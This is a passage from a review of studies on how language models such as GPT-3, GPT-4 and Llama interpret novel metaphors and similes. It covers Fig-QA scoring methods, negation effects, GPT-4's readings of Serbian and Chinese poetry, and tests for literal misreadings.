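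Some of the remaining sentences use stock phrases, such as "the cake was as light as a feather" and a plot as boring "as watching paint dry". Liu and colleagues claim only that a fair number of the phrases have probably never appeared in any training data.

Most of the sentences are also similes. Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026), in *As Easy as Rocket Science*, sorted the 9,110 sentences outside the test set by their wording and counted 7,170 similes and 1,940 metaphors. A simile often names the quality being compared. Someone who reads "as bright as coal" knows that the topic is brightness and only has to decide whether coal is bright. The metaphor "This job is a hammer to the knees" doesn't name the quality, so the reader has to work it out, though the two answer options narrow it down.

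### People, GPT-3 and RoBERTa in 2022

Ten volunteers, mostly graduate students, answered the 1,146 sentences of the test set, about 115 each. They saw no examples beforehand and chose the right paraphrase 94.4 percent of the time, or 95.4 percent excluding sentences they had said they were unsure about. Half of the volunteers were not native speakers of English, and only one person answered each sentence, so the score is a reasonable estimate of how such readers do but not an upper limit on human accuracy.

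Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on Fig-QA using likelihood scoring. It scored 68.4 percent without any training examples. RoBERTa scored 90.3 percent, but only after further training on thousands of other Fig-QA sentences, each supplied with both paraphrases. That training taught it this particular kind of choice, so its score is weaker evidence of how well a model can handle figurative language in ordinary use.

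Fig-QA has no matched set of conventional metaphors. GPT-3's 26-point deficit is therefore a distance from people and not a novelty drop.

The volunteers' 64 mistakes often involved rare words or unfamiliar cultural references. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, made some much odder mistakes even after training on Fig-QA. For example, it chose the paraphrase saying the ball is small for "the ball is a big red sun". Liu and colleagues note that Curie made only 13 of the volunteers' 64 mistakes. That is about a fifth, roughly Curie's error rate on the whole test, so the sentences that volunteers got wrong were no harder than average for Curie.

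People and the trained RoBERTa both did worse on sentences that require cultural knowledge. About a sixth of the test sentences are of this kind, including one in which a worker compared a disastrous construction project to the 2019 film of the musical *Cats*. People scored 90.0 percent on these sentences and RoBERTa 83.7, compared with 96.5 and 94.1 on sentences about how things look. The workers all lived in the United States, so some of the cultural mistakes may reflect where a reader comes from more than difficulty with metaphor.

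### GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-4 scored 91.3 percent on the same test set without any training examples, according to *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*. On 3.35 percent of the sentences, it replied that neither paraphrase was a direct interpretation, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those sentences, GPT-4 would have scored 94.4 percent, the same as people. Excluding them is generous to GPT-4, since they may have been harder than the rest, but the volunteers had no "neither" option and could always guess.

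The score rose 23 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but both the model and the test method changed. GPT-4 was much larger, and the researchers asked it directly which of the two paraphrases was the better interpretation, while Liu and colleagues had compared GPT-3's probabilities. It is unclear from these two scores alone how much each change contributed.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. The 2023 study considers it unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and Fig-QA appeared in June 2022. GPT-4 therefore could not have copied from Fig-QA itself, but it may have seen similar comparisons, and the study adds that the workers' metaphors are unlikely to be entirely original. Models trained after June 2022 may have seen Fig-QA itself.

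### Two ways to score one sentence

Owers and colleagues applied both scoring methods to the same models, which helps separate the two changes. For the simile "She's as gentle as a shark" in their paper, the right paraphrase is "She's vicious" and the wrong one is "She's very gentle".

Owers and colleagues carried out likelihood scoring in four steps:

1. Join the simile to each paraphrase with a connecting phrase, which gives "She's as gentle as a shark. In other words, she's vicious" and the same text ending in "she's very gentle".
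2. Record the probability that the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) after the tokens before it.
3. Average the logarithms of these probabilities, L = (1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where N is the number of tokens.
4. Count the answer as correct if the text ending in "vicious" has the higher L.

The two paraphrases never occur in the same text. The direct question instead uses one prompt that contains the simile and both paraphrases, labelled A and B, and asks which most accurately describes the simile's meaning. With the OpenAI models, Owers and colleagues took the next token as the answer. Meta's Llama models often produced chatty replies, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" instead. They also reversed the order of the paraphrases for every other pair of sentences, because models can favour the first option.

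For the Llama models, both methods use probabilities, one of a whole paraphrase and the other of a letter that stands for it. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these string scoring and label scoring in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*.

### Close to people by one method, far behind by the other

When Owers and colleagues asked the models directly, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people on the test set. The researchers recalculated the human score from the volunteers' answers as 94.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 93.1 to 95.8. With 1,146 sentences, the study could easily have missed a true gap of about one percentage point. Both models date from 2024, and the study included no newer models.

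Likelihood scoring gave much lower results. The researchers ran it on the 9,110 sentences outside the test set. They tried joining the simile and paraphrase with several connecting phrases ("that is to say", "in other words", "put differently"), with just a space, and with just a new line.

| Model | With a connecting phrase | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.6% | 65.1% |
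| Llama-3.1-405B | 74.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.6% | 64.6% |

Adding a phrase such as "in other words" improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points, probably because it makes a restatement likely to follow. In 2022, Liu and colleagues gained only 1 or 2 points with "that is to say".

Without a connecting phrase, all four Llama models scored slightly below GPT-3's 68.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the sentences differed and the Llama models had extra training to follow instructions, which can distort their probabilities. Still, models had hardly improved since GPT-3 by this measure. Most of the apparent progress on Fig-QA shows up only when researchers ask the question directly.

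The Llama models again did better when asked directly than under likelihood scoring on the same 9,110 sentences, so different sentences cannot explain the gap between the two methods. Llama-3.3-70B also did well in a separate study, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025), reaching 89.5 percent on the 1,094 sentences of Fig-QA's development set.

The low likelihood scores are also some evidence against wholesale memorisation. If a Llama model had learned each sentence together with its right paraphrase, the sentence should have made that paraphrase much more probable. This evidence is limited because the published data list the right and wrong paraphrases side by side, and a model could have learned both.

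### Why the methods disagree

Likelihood scoring can mark a model wrong even when the figurative sentence has shifted its predictions in the right direction. Suppose a model gives "vicious" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "she's", and the comparison with a shark raises this to 1 in 100. If "very gentle" still has a probability of 1 in 50, because both words are common, the model gets the item wrong, even when scores are averaged over tokens.

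In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared the probability GPT-3 gave a paraphrase after the figurative sentence with the probability it gave the paraphrase alone. The rank correlation was 0.74, a sign that GPT-3's choices depended heavily on which paraphrase was more probable to begin with. The correlation fell to 0.42 after GPT-3 was trained on Fig-QA.

A model that goes by the paraphrase alone will choose the same answer for both sentences of a pair, so Liu and colleagues also counted the pairs in which both answers were right. People got both right in 89.7 percent of pairs, and the trained RoBERTa did so in 80.4 percent. The paper gives 17.4 percent for GPT-3 Curie without training. Some drop from Curie's 65.4 percent on single sentences is believable, but one this large is hard to reconcile with that score, which would require both answers to be right in at least 31 percent of pairs.

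Another difficulty is that a figurative sentence has many good paraphrases. "She's fierce", "she's dangerous" and "she isn't gentle at all" are all acceptable paraphrases of the shark simile, and each takes some of the probability that might have gone to "she's vicious". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice tests in general and proposes a corrected score. One such correction, which Tsvilodub and colleagues include in their comparison, adjusts for how probable an answer is without the question. Owers and colleagues adjusted only for length.

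A direct question avoids both problems, since the letters "A" and "B" are equally short and common. It also shows the model what it is choosing between. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests that this side-by-side comparison matters. He tested seventeen models on where a sentence should carry stress. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a suitable reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. The smaller models did better under likelihood scoring, but several larger ones did much better when they had to choose between the two sentences. Yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time gave the worst results.

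Seeing both options may matter less on Fig-QA. Llama-3.3-70B reached 89.5 percent when Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri gave it one paraphrase at a time and asked whether it followed from the figurative sentence. Their prompt explained the task in detail, which may have helped, but the result suggests that much of the advantage comes from asking the model a question at all.

Pasternak's other explanation is that models rarely produce unrequested capitals or bold type, so a sentence containing them gets an erratic probability. When he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, accuracy fell further under likelihood scoring than on the forced choice. This explanation applies only partly to Fig-QA, because the unusual wording there is mostly in the figurative sentence, which is identical in both texts, and the paraphrases are in ordinary English.

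Direct questions are not always the better method. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried five scoring methods with four models on short scenes with metaphor, irony and other indirect language. Letter labels gave the best results for three of the models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, letting the model write its own answer worked best, and using the probabilities of whole answers also worked better than labels.

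A model in a conversation seldom receives two candidate paraphrases, so Owers and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring may be closer to real use. But the model doesn't have to produce a crowdworker's exact words either. Liu and colleagues came nearer to ordinary use by having GPT-3 write four continuations of each figurative sentence in a tenth of the test set. At least one continuation was correct for 78.1 percent of the sentences, but all four were correct for only 19.3 percent.

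A score of 70 percent under likelihood scoring is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the other 30 percent of the sentences. A high score on the direct question is better evidence, but only that the model can tell a sentence's meaning from its opposite when given both.

### Gentle as a shark

Owers and colleagues distinguish intensifying similes, which strengthen the adjective ("she's as gentle as a puppy"), from negating ones, which reverse it ("she's as gentle as a shark"). Liu and colleagues had already noticed that many mistakes, by people as well as models, involved what they called sarcastic metaphors, such as "the girl was as bubbly as still water". Someone who attends only to "bubbly" will wrongly choose the paraphrase that she was vivacious.

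Outside the test set, Owers and colleagues found 3,302 similes that, with two exceptions, came in pairs of one intensifying and one negating simile. When they asked the models directly, every model except Llama-3.1-405B did significantly worse on the negating similes. All the models did about equally well on the intensifying ones, so the differences between models came mostly from the negating ones. On the test set, people scored 93.4 percent on negating similes and 94.0 percent on intensifying ones. The models again tended to do worse on the negating similes there, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o-mini. The test set contains just 334 of these similes, too few to detect a small effect.

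Likelihood scoring reversed the result, with the Llama models doing better on negating similes. Owers and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained many ironic similes. Alternatively, the models may have assigned a higher likelihood to the negative paraphrase regardless of the simile. Both similes in a pair share the same two options, so a model that tends to rate "it's not fun at all" as more likely than "it's very fun" will do well on "as fun as stubbing your toe" and badly on "as fun as a bowl of nachos". The advantage was indeed larger when one paraphrase contained "not" than when it used an opposite adjective such as "vicious". Words like "at all" are also easy to predict after "not fun", which raises the average likelihood of the negative paraphrase.

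SBERT, an older kind of model, had the opposite bias. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and Owers and colleagues had it choose the paraphrase whose numbers were most similar to those of the figurative sentence. This method is easily misled when the wrong paraphrase shares a word with the figurative sentence, as it does with "gentle" in "She's as gentle as a shark." A small version of SBERT was right for 57 percent of all sentences. The researchers then compared the correct paraphrases at the two ends of a dimension related to negation. Accuracy was 22 percent, far worse than guessing, at the end where 41 percent of the paraphrases contained a negation, and 83 percent at the end where none did.

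Negation may also explain why metaphors seemed no harder than similes. Every model in the study did at least as well on Fig-QA's metaphors as on its similes, although a metaphor usually leaves the relevant quality unstated. People scored about the same on both, 94.3 and 94.6 percent. Owers and colleagues point out that 29 percent of the similes belong to pairs with an explicit negation in one paraphrase, compared with 12 percent of the metaphors. They did not compare the two forms with negation held constant, so this explanation is a conjecture.

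### The same negations in literal sentences

Models also have trouble with negation in literal sentences, so the figurative wording might not be the cause of their errors. To check this, Owers and colleagues took 128 pairs of intensifying and negating similes and wrote a literal version of each sentence, 256 in all. "That man has the honesty of a crook" became "that man is deceitful", with the options "the man is honest" and "the man is not honest".

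Every model did at least as well on the literal sentences as on the figurative ones, under both scoring methods. With direct questions, the models were highly accurate on both kinds of literal sentence and on intensifying similes, and less accurate only on negating similes. Owers and colleagues conclude that the combination of figurative language and negation is particularly difficult.

The pattern supports the researchers, but the literal and figurative sets also differ in other ways. The literal sentences are shorter, and the researchers simplified their paraphrases so that the two options differ only by the word "not". The original paraphrases are less uniform. For example, "he's as busy as a sloth" is paraphrased as "he's lazy, not busy at all". The control is also small. With 128 negating similes, a model that gets 85 percent right has a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise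 enough to detect a large difference between literal and figurative negation but not to measure a small one.

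## Can models explain poetic metaphors they have probably never seen?

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote better explanations of metaphors from Serbian poetry than any of 39 American college students, according to raters who did not know that a model had taken part. Both GPT-4 and the students scored lower on metaphors that had no match online, and the researchers detected no difference in how much their scores dropped. The experiment comes close to measuring any extra drop for GPT-4, but it could easily have missed one.

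*Interpretation of Novel Literary Metaphors by Humans and GPT-4* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2024) describes only this experiment. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, adds a study of whole poems and is the source of GPT-4's Fig-QA score.

### Checking that a metaphor is new to a model

A metaphor that is new to most readers may still be in a model's training data, and OpenAI has not published the data it used for GPT-4. Ichien and colleagues took their metaphors from poems that few English speakers have read, because new metaphors written by researchers tend to be less apt.

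A literary expert extracted the metaphors from about 65 Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. After merging similar ones and rewriting each in the form "A is B", the researchers had 55, including "a cemetery is a sad theatre" and "a waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse". Serbian speakers rated the originals as highly apt but did not know them well. Two translators put them into English, and a third checked the result. Translation made it less likely that GPT-4 had seen the same wording in training. It also let the researchers test GPT-4 in English, which it handled better than Serbian.

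The researchers then checked in three ways whether GPT-4 had already seen the metaphors. They first asked it about two papers that discuss some of them. GPT-4 could summarise one, from 2019, but when they asked for examples, it gave metaphors that weren't in the paper. The other came out in March 2023, too late for GPT-4's training data. Neither paper contained the interpretations that GPT-4 later wrote.

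For the second check, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of the poems, in Serbian, and asked which ones it could analyse. It named 14. For each of these, they gave it the title, author and text without the lines containing the metaphors, and asked for the missing lines. GPT-4 got none of them right, and instead wrote lines imitating the poet's style.

Finally, they searched Google for the exact wording of each English translation. They found 19 of the 55 on pages published before 2022. "Love is radiance", for example, appears in a poem by Miklos Zoltai that went online in 2016.

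These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 copied its answers from a discussion of the poems. They are weaker evidence that each comparison was absent from its training data. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and the missing-line check covered only the 14 poems that GPT-4 had claimed to know. A search for exact words also misses the same comparison worded differently. Some of the comparisons, such as "old age is winter" and "a woman is a flower", are old in English too. The researchers partly allowed for this by including in their analysis whether each metaphor had an online match.

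### GPT-4 against 39 students

The students studied psychology at the University of California, Los Angeles, and took part for course credit. The prompt was "Please provide an interpretation for the following expression", followed by the sentence. It did not use the word "metaphor", so neither the students nor the model was told to look for a figurative meaning.

Each student interpreted all 55 metaphors, which appeared at random either in the original order or with target and source reversed ("radiance is love"). GPT-4 interpreted both versions of every metaphor, 110 sentences in total, each in a new chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Because GPT-4 tended to write more than the students, the researchers asked it for a short, one-sentence answer.

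Three undergraduates scored the answers from 0 to 2. An answer earned 2 points if it applied properties of the source to the target and they described the target aptly, and 1 point if the properties were less appropriate. Answers that were blank or made no comparison got 0. The raters had also interpreted every metaphor themselves and scored one another's interpretations, and they used those scores as a guide. The researchers shuffled the answers so that raters could not recognise the same writer across sentences.

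GPT-4 outscored every student, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .045) because the analysis counted GPT-4 as one participant. If GPT-4 were just a fortieth student, it would still have a 1 in 40 chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last, so a result this extreme would happen about 5 percent of the time.

The published versions give different sizes for GPT-4's advantage. Ichien and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.94 in the journal article but .194 in the conference paper. The first would make GPT-4's odds of getting a higher score about seven times a typical student's, and the second only 1.2 times. The larger figure is more plausible. About 22 percent of the students' scores were 0, compared with 2 percent of GPT-4's, so GPT-4's odds of avoiding a 0 were more than ten times as high.

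Those zeros also account for some of GPT-4's lead, so the test measured diligence to some extent, as well as understanding. GPT-4 always offered an interpretation, while students working for course credit sometimes left a blank or wrote something that wasn't a comparison.

### Did novelty cost GPT-4 more?

Scores were lower for the 36 metaphors without an online match (p = .022). The students supplied about 95 percent of the answers, so this result mostly reflects their scores, but the researchers report that GPT-4 also scored lower on these metaphors. They tested whether its drop differed from the students' by removing the term for that difference from their statistical model, which then fitted the scores about equally well (p = .81).

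This study came closer to testing for an excess drop than the earlier comparisons of conventional and novel metaphors, because people and GPT-4 interpreted the same metaphors and the same raters scored all the interpretations. However, the analysis compared odds, whereas an excess drop is defined in percentage points. A metaphor with an online match had about 1.5 times the odds of a higher score. That would raise a 50 percent chance of full marks to 59 percent, but a 90 percent chance only to 93 percent. The same proportional drop in odds could therefore mean a smaller drop in percentage points for GPT-4 than for people.

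The larger problem is that the test was too small to reliably detect a moderate difference. GPT-4 gave only 38 answers for metaphors with an online match and 72 for those without. If its scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its drop would have a standard error of about 0.1. The study would have had only an even chance of detecting an excess drop of 0.2 points, a tenth of the scale.

The raters also agreed less about GPT-4's answers than about the students', with Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters between .11 and .30 for GPT-4 and between .41 and .57 for the students. Ichien and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of answers from GPT-4. A smaller sample makes kappa less precise, but it should not lower all three values. A likelier reason is that nearly all of GPT-4's answers got 1 or 2 points, which left the raters few clear differences to agree on. If the scores barely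 separate GPT-4's better answers from its worse ones, they are also a poor test of whether novelty made its answers worse.

An online match is also a rough measure of familiarity. Short sentences such as "love is radiance" are more likely to have a match by chance than longer ones such as "a waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse." Metaphors without a match may therefore be more intricate as well as less familiar. All 55 metaphors came from poems, so the comparison is between more and less familiar literary metaphors, not between stock phrases and new ones. Even a precise result for GPT-4 in March 2023 would not show how other models behave.

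### Metaphors in reverse

The reversed sentences tested whether GPT-4 would repair a metaphor that made little sense as written. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to communicate something useful, so they look for a sensible meaning in odd remarks. Someone who reads "a butterfly is a man" may therefore answer as if it said "a man is a butterfly". One answer to the reversed sentence was that a man goes through many phases of growth.

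People restored the original sense in 50 percent of their answers to reversed metaphors, and GPT-4 did so in 56 percent. They tended to restore the same metaphors, with a correlation of .79 across the 55 metaphors between GPT-4's choice and the share of people who restored the original. Reversal lowered the scores of both, even though the raters had instructions not to penalise an answer for switching the two halves. The effect did not differ detectably between GPT-4 and people (p = .92).

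This is good evidence that GPT-4 did more than look up stored interpretations, since explanations of reversed Serbian metaphors are even less likely to be in its training data. Ichien and colleagues take it as a sign that GPT-4 is sensitive to Grice's principle. But the same pattern might arise if GPT-4 always described the more abstract half of a metaphor, without inferring what a speaker could have meant. It restored "radiance is love" by describing love, which is more abstract than radiance and a more usual topic for a poem. It did not restore "a sad theatre is a cemetery" or "a wild, unbridled horse is a waterfall", where both halves are concrete. Three examples are too few to decide between the explanations, and people may also default to describing the more abstract half.

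### Eight new poems

A poem gives a reader more context than a single sentence, but its metaphors may run through every line. To study whole poems, the researchers collected eight, each 10 to 29 lines long. Koon Woon wrote three, Holyoak, one of the researchers, wrote another three, and Amanda Gorman and Jay Parini wrote one each. Six were unpublished, and the other two had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 could not identify any of the eight.

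Woon, who has also edited a poetry journal, then judged GPT-4's interpretations without knowing where they came from. He started with the interpretations of his own three poems, whose intended meaning he knew best. He graded the first seven interpretations "excellent" and the last "good", and said that all of them captured the poem's symbolic meaning. According to the study's preprint, the poets themselves found GPT-4's interpretations highly accurate for seven of the eight poems.

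Holyoak's poem "A Skimming Stone" uses a stone skipping over water to reflect on life and death. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was like the child in the poem or like the stone, GPT-4 replied that the speaker begins as the child who watches and becomes the stone. Holyoak confirmed that he had intended this shift.

Woon also thought the interpretations were weak at conveying how a poem feels to a reader, and he suspected that the "critic" followed a formula and might be an AI program. He compared the interpretations to "a meal that looks done right, even beautifully appealing, but without zesty taste".

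The poem study is stronger than the Serbian one because the texts were almost certainly new to GPT-4 and the judge was an expert. But Woon saw no human interpretations, so his grades can't show whether GPT-4 did better or worse than a good human reader. The study also had no older poems for comparison, so it can't show how much worse, if at all, GPT-4 does on new ones.

### How high a standard did GPT-4 meet?

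Students taking part for course credit are a modest standard for interpreting poetry. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 400 online participants to identify features of three published poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B", and explain their effects. Participants who saw one AI interpretation beneath each poem did better than those who worked alone, which shows that ordinary readers have room to improve. Those who relied heavily on the interpretation did especially well, so some of the gain may have come from borrowing its ideas. The study does not show how models handle new poems, but it makes GPT-4's lead over the students less surprising.

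The raters were also undergraduates, and untrained readers can be unreliable judges of poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Lamb and colleagues in which non-experts often gave their lowest ratings to poems classed as good and their highest to poems classed as bad. The raters in the Serbian study had a scoring guide, and deciding whether an explanation fits a one-line metaphor is probably easier than judging a poem's quality, but expert raters might still have ranked the answers differently.

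GPT-4 may also have earned marks for its prose. OpenAI had trained it partly on human ratings of its answers, so it had learned to write in a way that people rate highly. It interpreted "love is radiance" to mean that love is "the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives". Here "glowing" and "illuminates" mostly repeat the metaphor, and only "uplifts" adds much about love, though the answer sounds complete. Likewise, GPT-4 explained the cemetery as a stage where people commemorate the final acts of life, which repeats the theatre metaphor instead of explaining it. The scoring rules did not require literal explanations. A stricter test could require them, or have someone rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before the raters saw them.

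### Chinese poets judge GPT-4

In *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) used expert judges on a larger scale. Six professional poets each supplied eight poems they had recently written. Forty of the 48 poems were of common modern types, and the other eight drew heavily on classical Chinese literature. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 interpreted all of them, and each poet scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 to 100 on eight aspects.

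Average scores ranged from 76 to 81 for the common poems and from 74 to 89 for the classical ones. A score of 73 out of 100 means partial agreement with one poet about one poem, so when Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the poets in over 73 percent of cases, this does not mean that 73 percent of its interpretations were right.

The poets were less satisfied when GPT-4 had to choose the most poetic sentence in each poem. It chose the poet's own favourite in 20 of the 48 poems. In three, it chose a sentence that the poet thought had no poetic quality. Wang and colleagues consider this a poor result, but it is far better than chance. The poems average about 16 lines, so picking lines at random would match the poet in only about three poems. Without other human readers' choices for comparison, it is hard to say what a good score would be.

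GPT-4 reliably identified figures of speech marked by a word such as "like", "as" or "is", but did much worse, and sometimes failed completely, when there was no such word. Every metaphor in the Serbian study had the form "A is B" because the researchers had rewritten the poets' lines that way. In doing so, they had already found the metaphor and separated its target from its source. GPT-4 only had to explain the connection, so its high scores may overstate how well it would have handled the original lines.

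Wang and colleagues also had other models score GPT-4's interpretations on the same scale the poets used. The table shows average scores for the 40 common poems.

| Aspect | Poets | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 80.33 | 92.38 | 94.70 |
| Language | 79.05 | 89.38 | 92.03 |
| Imagery | 81.18 | 94.00 | 96.33 |
| Rhetorical techniques | 77.83 | 88.50 | 91.40 |
| Rhythm | 76.15 | 88.00 | 90.35 |
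| Making the familiar strange | 79.40 | 87.38 | 93.90 |
| Thought and emotion | 78.80 | 91.75 | 95.23 |
| Modernity | 79.88 | 93.25 | 96.75 |

Both models gave higher scores than the poets did on every aspect, by 8 to 17 points. A study that relies on a model to grade explanations of poetry could therefore rate them much higher than the poets would.

The same team tried to correct this in a second paper, *Poller* (2026). Its poets' scores are identical to those for the 40 common poems, so it is not an independent test of GPT-4's understanding. *Poller* gave each grading model a description of the poet's life, views and reviews, and told it to take the poet's role and state that role before scoring. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between its average score and the poets' fell from 14.4 points to 6.1. The method makes models less generous, but this does not show that it makes them better judges, because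 a grader can match the poets' average while disagreeing with them about which interpretations are good.

Newer models may interpret such poems better than GPT-4 did, but they still have difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on Peony, a new benchmark for the reasoning that modern Chinese poems require beyond the surface meaning of their words. They found limitations both when the models answered directly and when the models used a "thinking" mode to work through a problem before answering.

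## Do models take novel figurative language literally?

Language models sometimes read conventional metaphors literally, and in 2022 even the largest did so more often than people did. Few studies have tested whether models make this mistake more often with novel metaphors. Most tests of novel metaphors can't detect literal readings, and most tests that can detect them use conventional metaphors or mix the two kinds.

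A wrong answer is a literal reading only if it takes the words in their ordinary sense. Fig-QA, the test built from newly written figurative sentences, offers no such answer, only the right figurative meaning and its opposite. A model that took "this job is a hammer to the knees" to be about a real hammer would still have to choose between two figurative meanings, and would often be right by luck.

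### Wrong answers that are not literal

Offering more wrong answers doesn't help unless one of them is literal. Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, used metaphors from the Katz corpus, a collection that psychologists published in 1988 with people's ratings of familiarity and other qualities. They kept 280 metaphors, leaving out derogatory and dated ones and most of the literary ones, which people had found harder to understand. For each metaphor they wrote four paraphrases and gave them scores from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The paraphrases for "a bagpipe is a newborn baby" were:

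| Score | Paraphrase | Relation to the metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A bagpipe is loud | Apt property of the source |
| 3 | A bagpipe is delicate | Less apt property of the source |
| 2 | A bagpipe is a musical instrument | Fact about the target, unrelated to the source |
| 1 | A bagpipe is quiet | Opposite of the best paraphrase |

None of the four answer options is a literal reading, which would be that a bagpipe is a human infant. The option that a bagpipe is a musical instrument uses words in their ordinary sense, but it leaves out the baby, so a model that chooses it has not taken the metaphor literally.

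Prystawski and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on 150 of the metaphors, after showing them ten solved examples. Choosing at random would give an average score of 2.5. The smaller version, Curie, scored 2.49, and the larger one, DaVinci, scored 3.71. DaVinci's average was 0.29 points below the maximum of 4, which could mean an error rate anywhere from 10 to 29 percent, depending on how bad its wrong choices were. DaVinci did use the metaphors to choose, because it scored only 2.72 when it saw the paraphrases without them.

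The two errors that the researchers describe in detail come from Curie, which had instructions to reason before answering. For "memories are the roots that clutch", it wrote that roots hold the soil in place, then chose "memories are long" over "memories are stabilizing". Roots are long too, so it seems to have picked a real but less apt property. For "love is a flower", it wrote that a flower is beautiful, then chose "love is an emotion" although another option said that love is beautiful and grows. Curie's answers didn't match its reasoning, but it didn't treat the source as a real plant in either case.

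### Reasoning before the answer

Prystawski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning would improve the models' choices. They added different kinds of explanation to the ten examples so that the model would write a similar one before each answer. Two kinds came from theories of how people understand metaphors. One named the question the speaker was implicitly addressing, such as how a bagpipe sounds, and then the property that answered it. The other stated a property of the source and said that the target shared it, much as in Bowdle and Gentner's comparison account. Two other kinds served as controls.

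| Explanation in the examples | Curie | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 3.71 |
| True but irrelevant fact, such as that bagpipes come from Scotland | 2.55 | 3.58 |
| Target and source named, no shared property | 2.63 | 3.84 |
| Question the speaker is addressing | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| Property shared by target and source | 2.72 | 3.68 |

Curie did significantly better than chance only with the two theory-based explanations, and even with the better of them, its improvement over no explanation fell just short of statistical significance. DaVinci scored highest when the explanations named only the target and the source. This fits poorly with both theories, which imply that finding the shared property should matter most. However, DaVinci was already close to the maximum score, and the confidence intervals for its scores of 3.71 and 3.84 overlap.

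In the same study, DaVinci chose better paraphrases for metaphors that people had rated as more familiar when it was given no explanations. With explanations, the effect was no longer significant, and Prystawski and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the model less dependent on having similar metaphors in its training data. But there is little evidence that the effect changed. The estimated effect of familiarity was 0.35 without explanations (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.73) and 0.20 with the speaker's question (−0.14 to 0.56). It fell just as much, to 0.19, with irrelevant facts about bagpipes, which can't have helped DaVinci reason about the metaphor.

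The right paraphrases may also have been easier to guess for familiar metaphors. When DaVinci was given only the paraphrases, it scored 0.33 points higher on those for the 30 most familiar metaphors than on those for the 30 least familiar. When it was given the metaphors too, the gap was 0.13. Both gaps are imprecise because each group had only 30 metaphors.

### Tests with a literal answer

Comșa, Eisenschlos and Narayanan (2022) built *MiQA*, a test of 300 questions, from a published list of 100 basic conventional metaphors, such as treating understanding as seeing. They wrote 150 sets of four sentences. One set pairs "I see what you mean" with its consequence "I understand you", and the literal "I see what you are pointing at" with its consequence "my eyes are working well". Half of the questions ask which of the two consequences a metaphorical sentence could imply, and the only wrong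 answer is the consequence of the literal sentence. A model that answers that "I see what you mean" implies working eyes has apparently taken "see" literally.

The table gives the percentage of these questions on which models and 15 adult volunteers chose the literal consequence. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters in its largest version.

| | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
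|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| PaLM, largest version | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 49.3 | 44.3 |
| People | 0.4 | not tested |

Without examples, the two largest models chose the literal reading far more often than people did. A few examples eliminated most of these choices, so the models had probably misunderstood the task more often than the metaphor. Curie's 49 percent is what guessing would produce. Because the literal reading was the only wrong answer, random errors were counted as literal readings, and the figure doesn't show that Curie took half of the metaphors literally.

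The other half of the questions instead ask, for example, which sentence implies that "my eyes are working well", where the wrong choice is "I see what you mean". Given no examples, DaVinci made this mistake on 22.7 percent of the questions, compared with 3.6 percent for people. Comșa and colleagues designed these questions to catch models that interpret the literal consequence metaphorically. But a model that took "I see what you mean" literally would make the same mistake, because the sentence would then imply working eyes. The errors could therefore come from misreading either sentence.

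Comșa and colleagues also let PaLM answer in its own words. They asked, for example, whether "I am sticking to my plans" could imply "I am using an adhesive". PaLM scored 71.7 percent without examples and 88.9 percent with five. All 150 questions paired a metaphor with a literal consequence, so a tendency to say no would raise a model's score. Some of PaLM's wrong answers also didn't come from reading the metaphor literally. When asked whether "I have to move ahead with my project" could imply that "a trolley could help", PaLM suggested that the trolley was a reference to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy.

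Separating literal readings from random errors requires several kinds of wrong answer. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, included them in questions about short stories. In one, two men are discussing an investment company and one of them, Bob, says, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts." The reader has to say what he means:

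- They buy stocks hoping for future profit (right).
- Squirrels were hired to work in the company (literal).
- The investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do (labelled "plausible literal").
- The investors dress and eat well (wrong figurative meaning).
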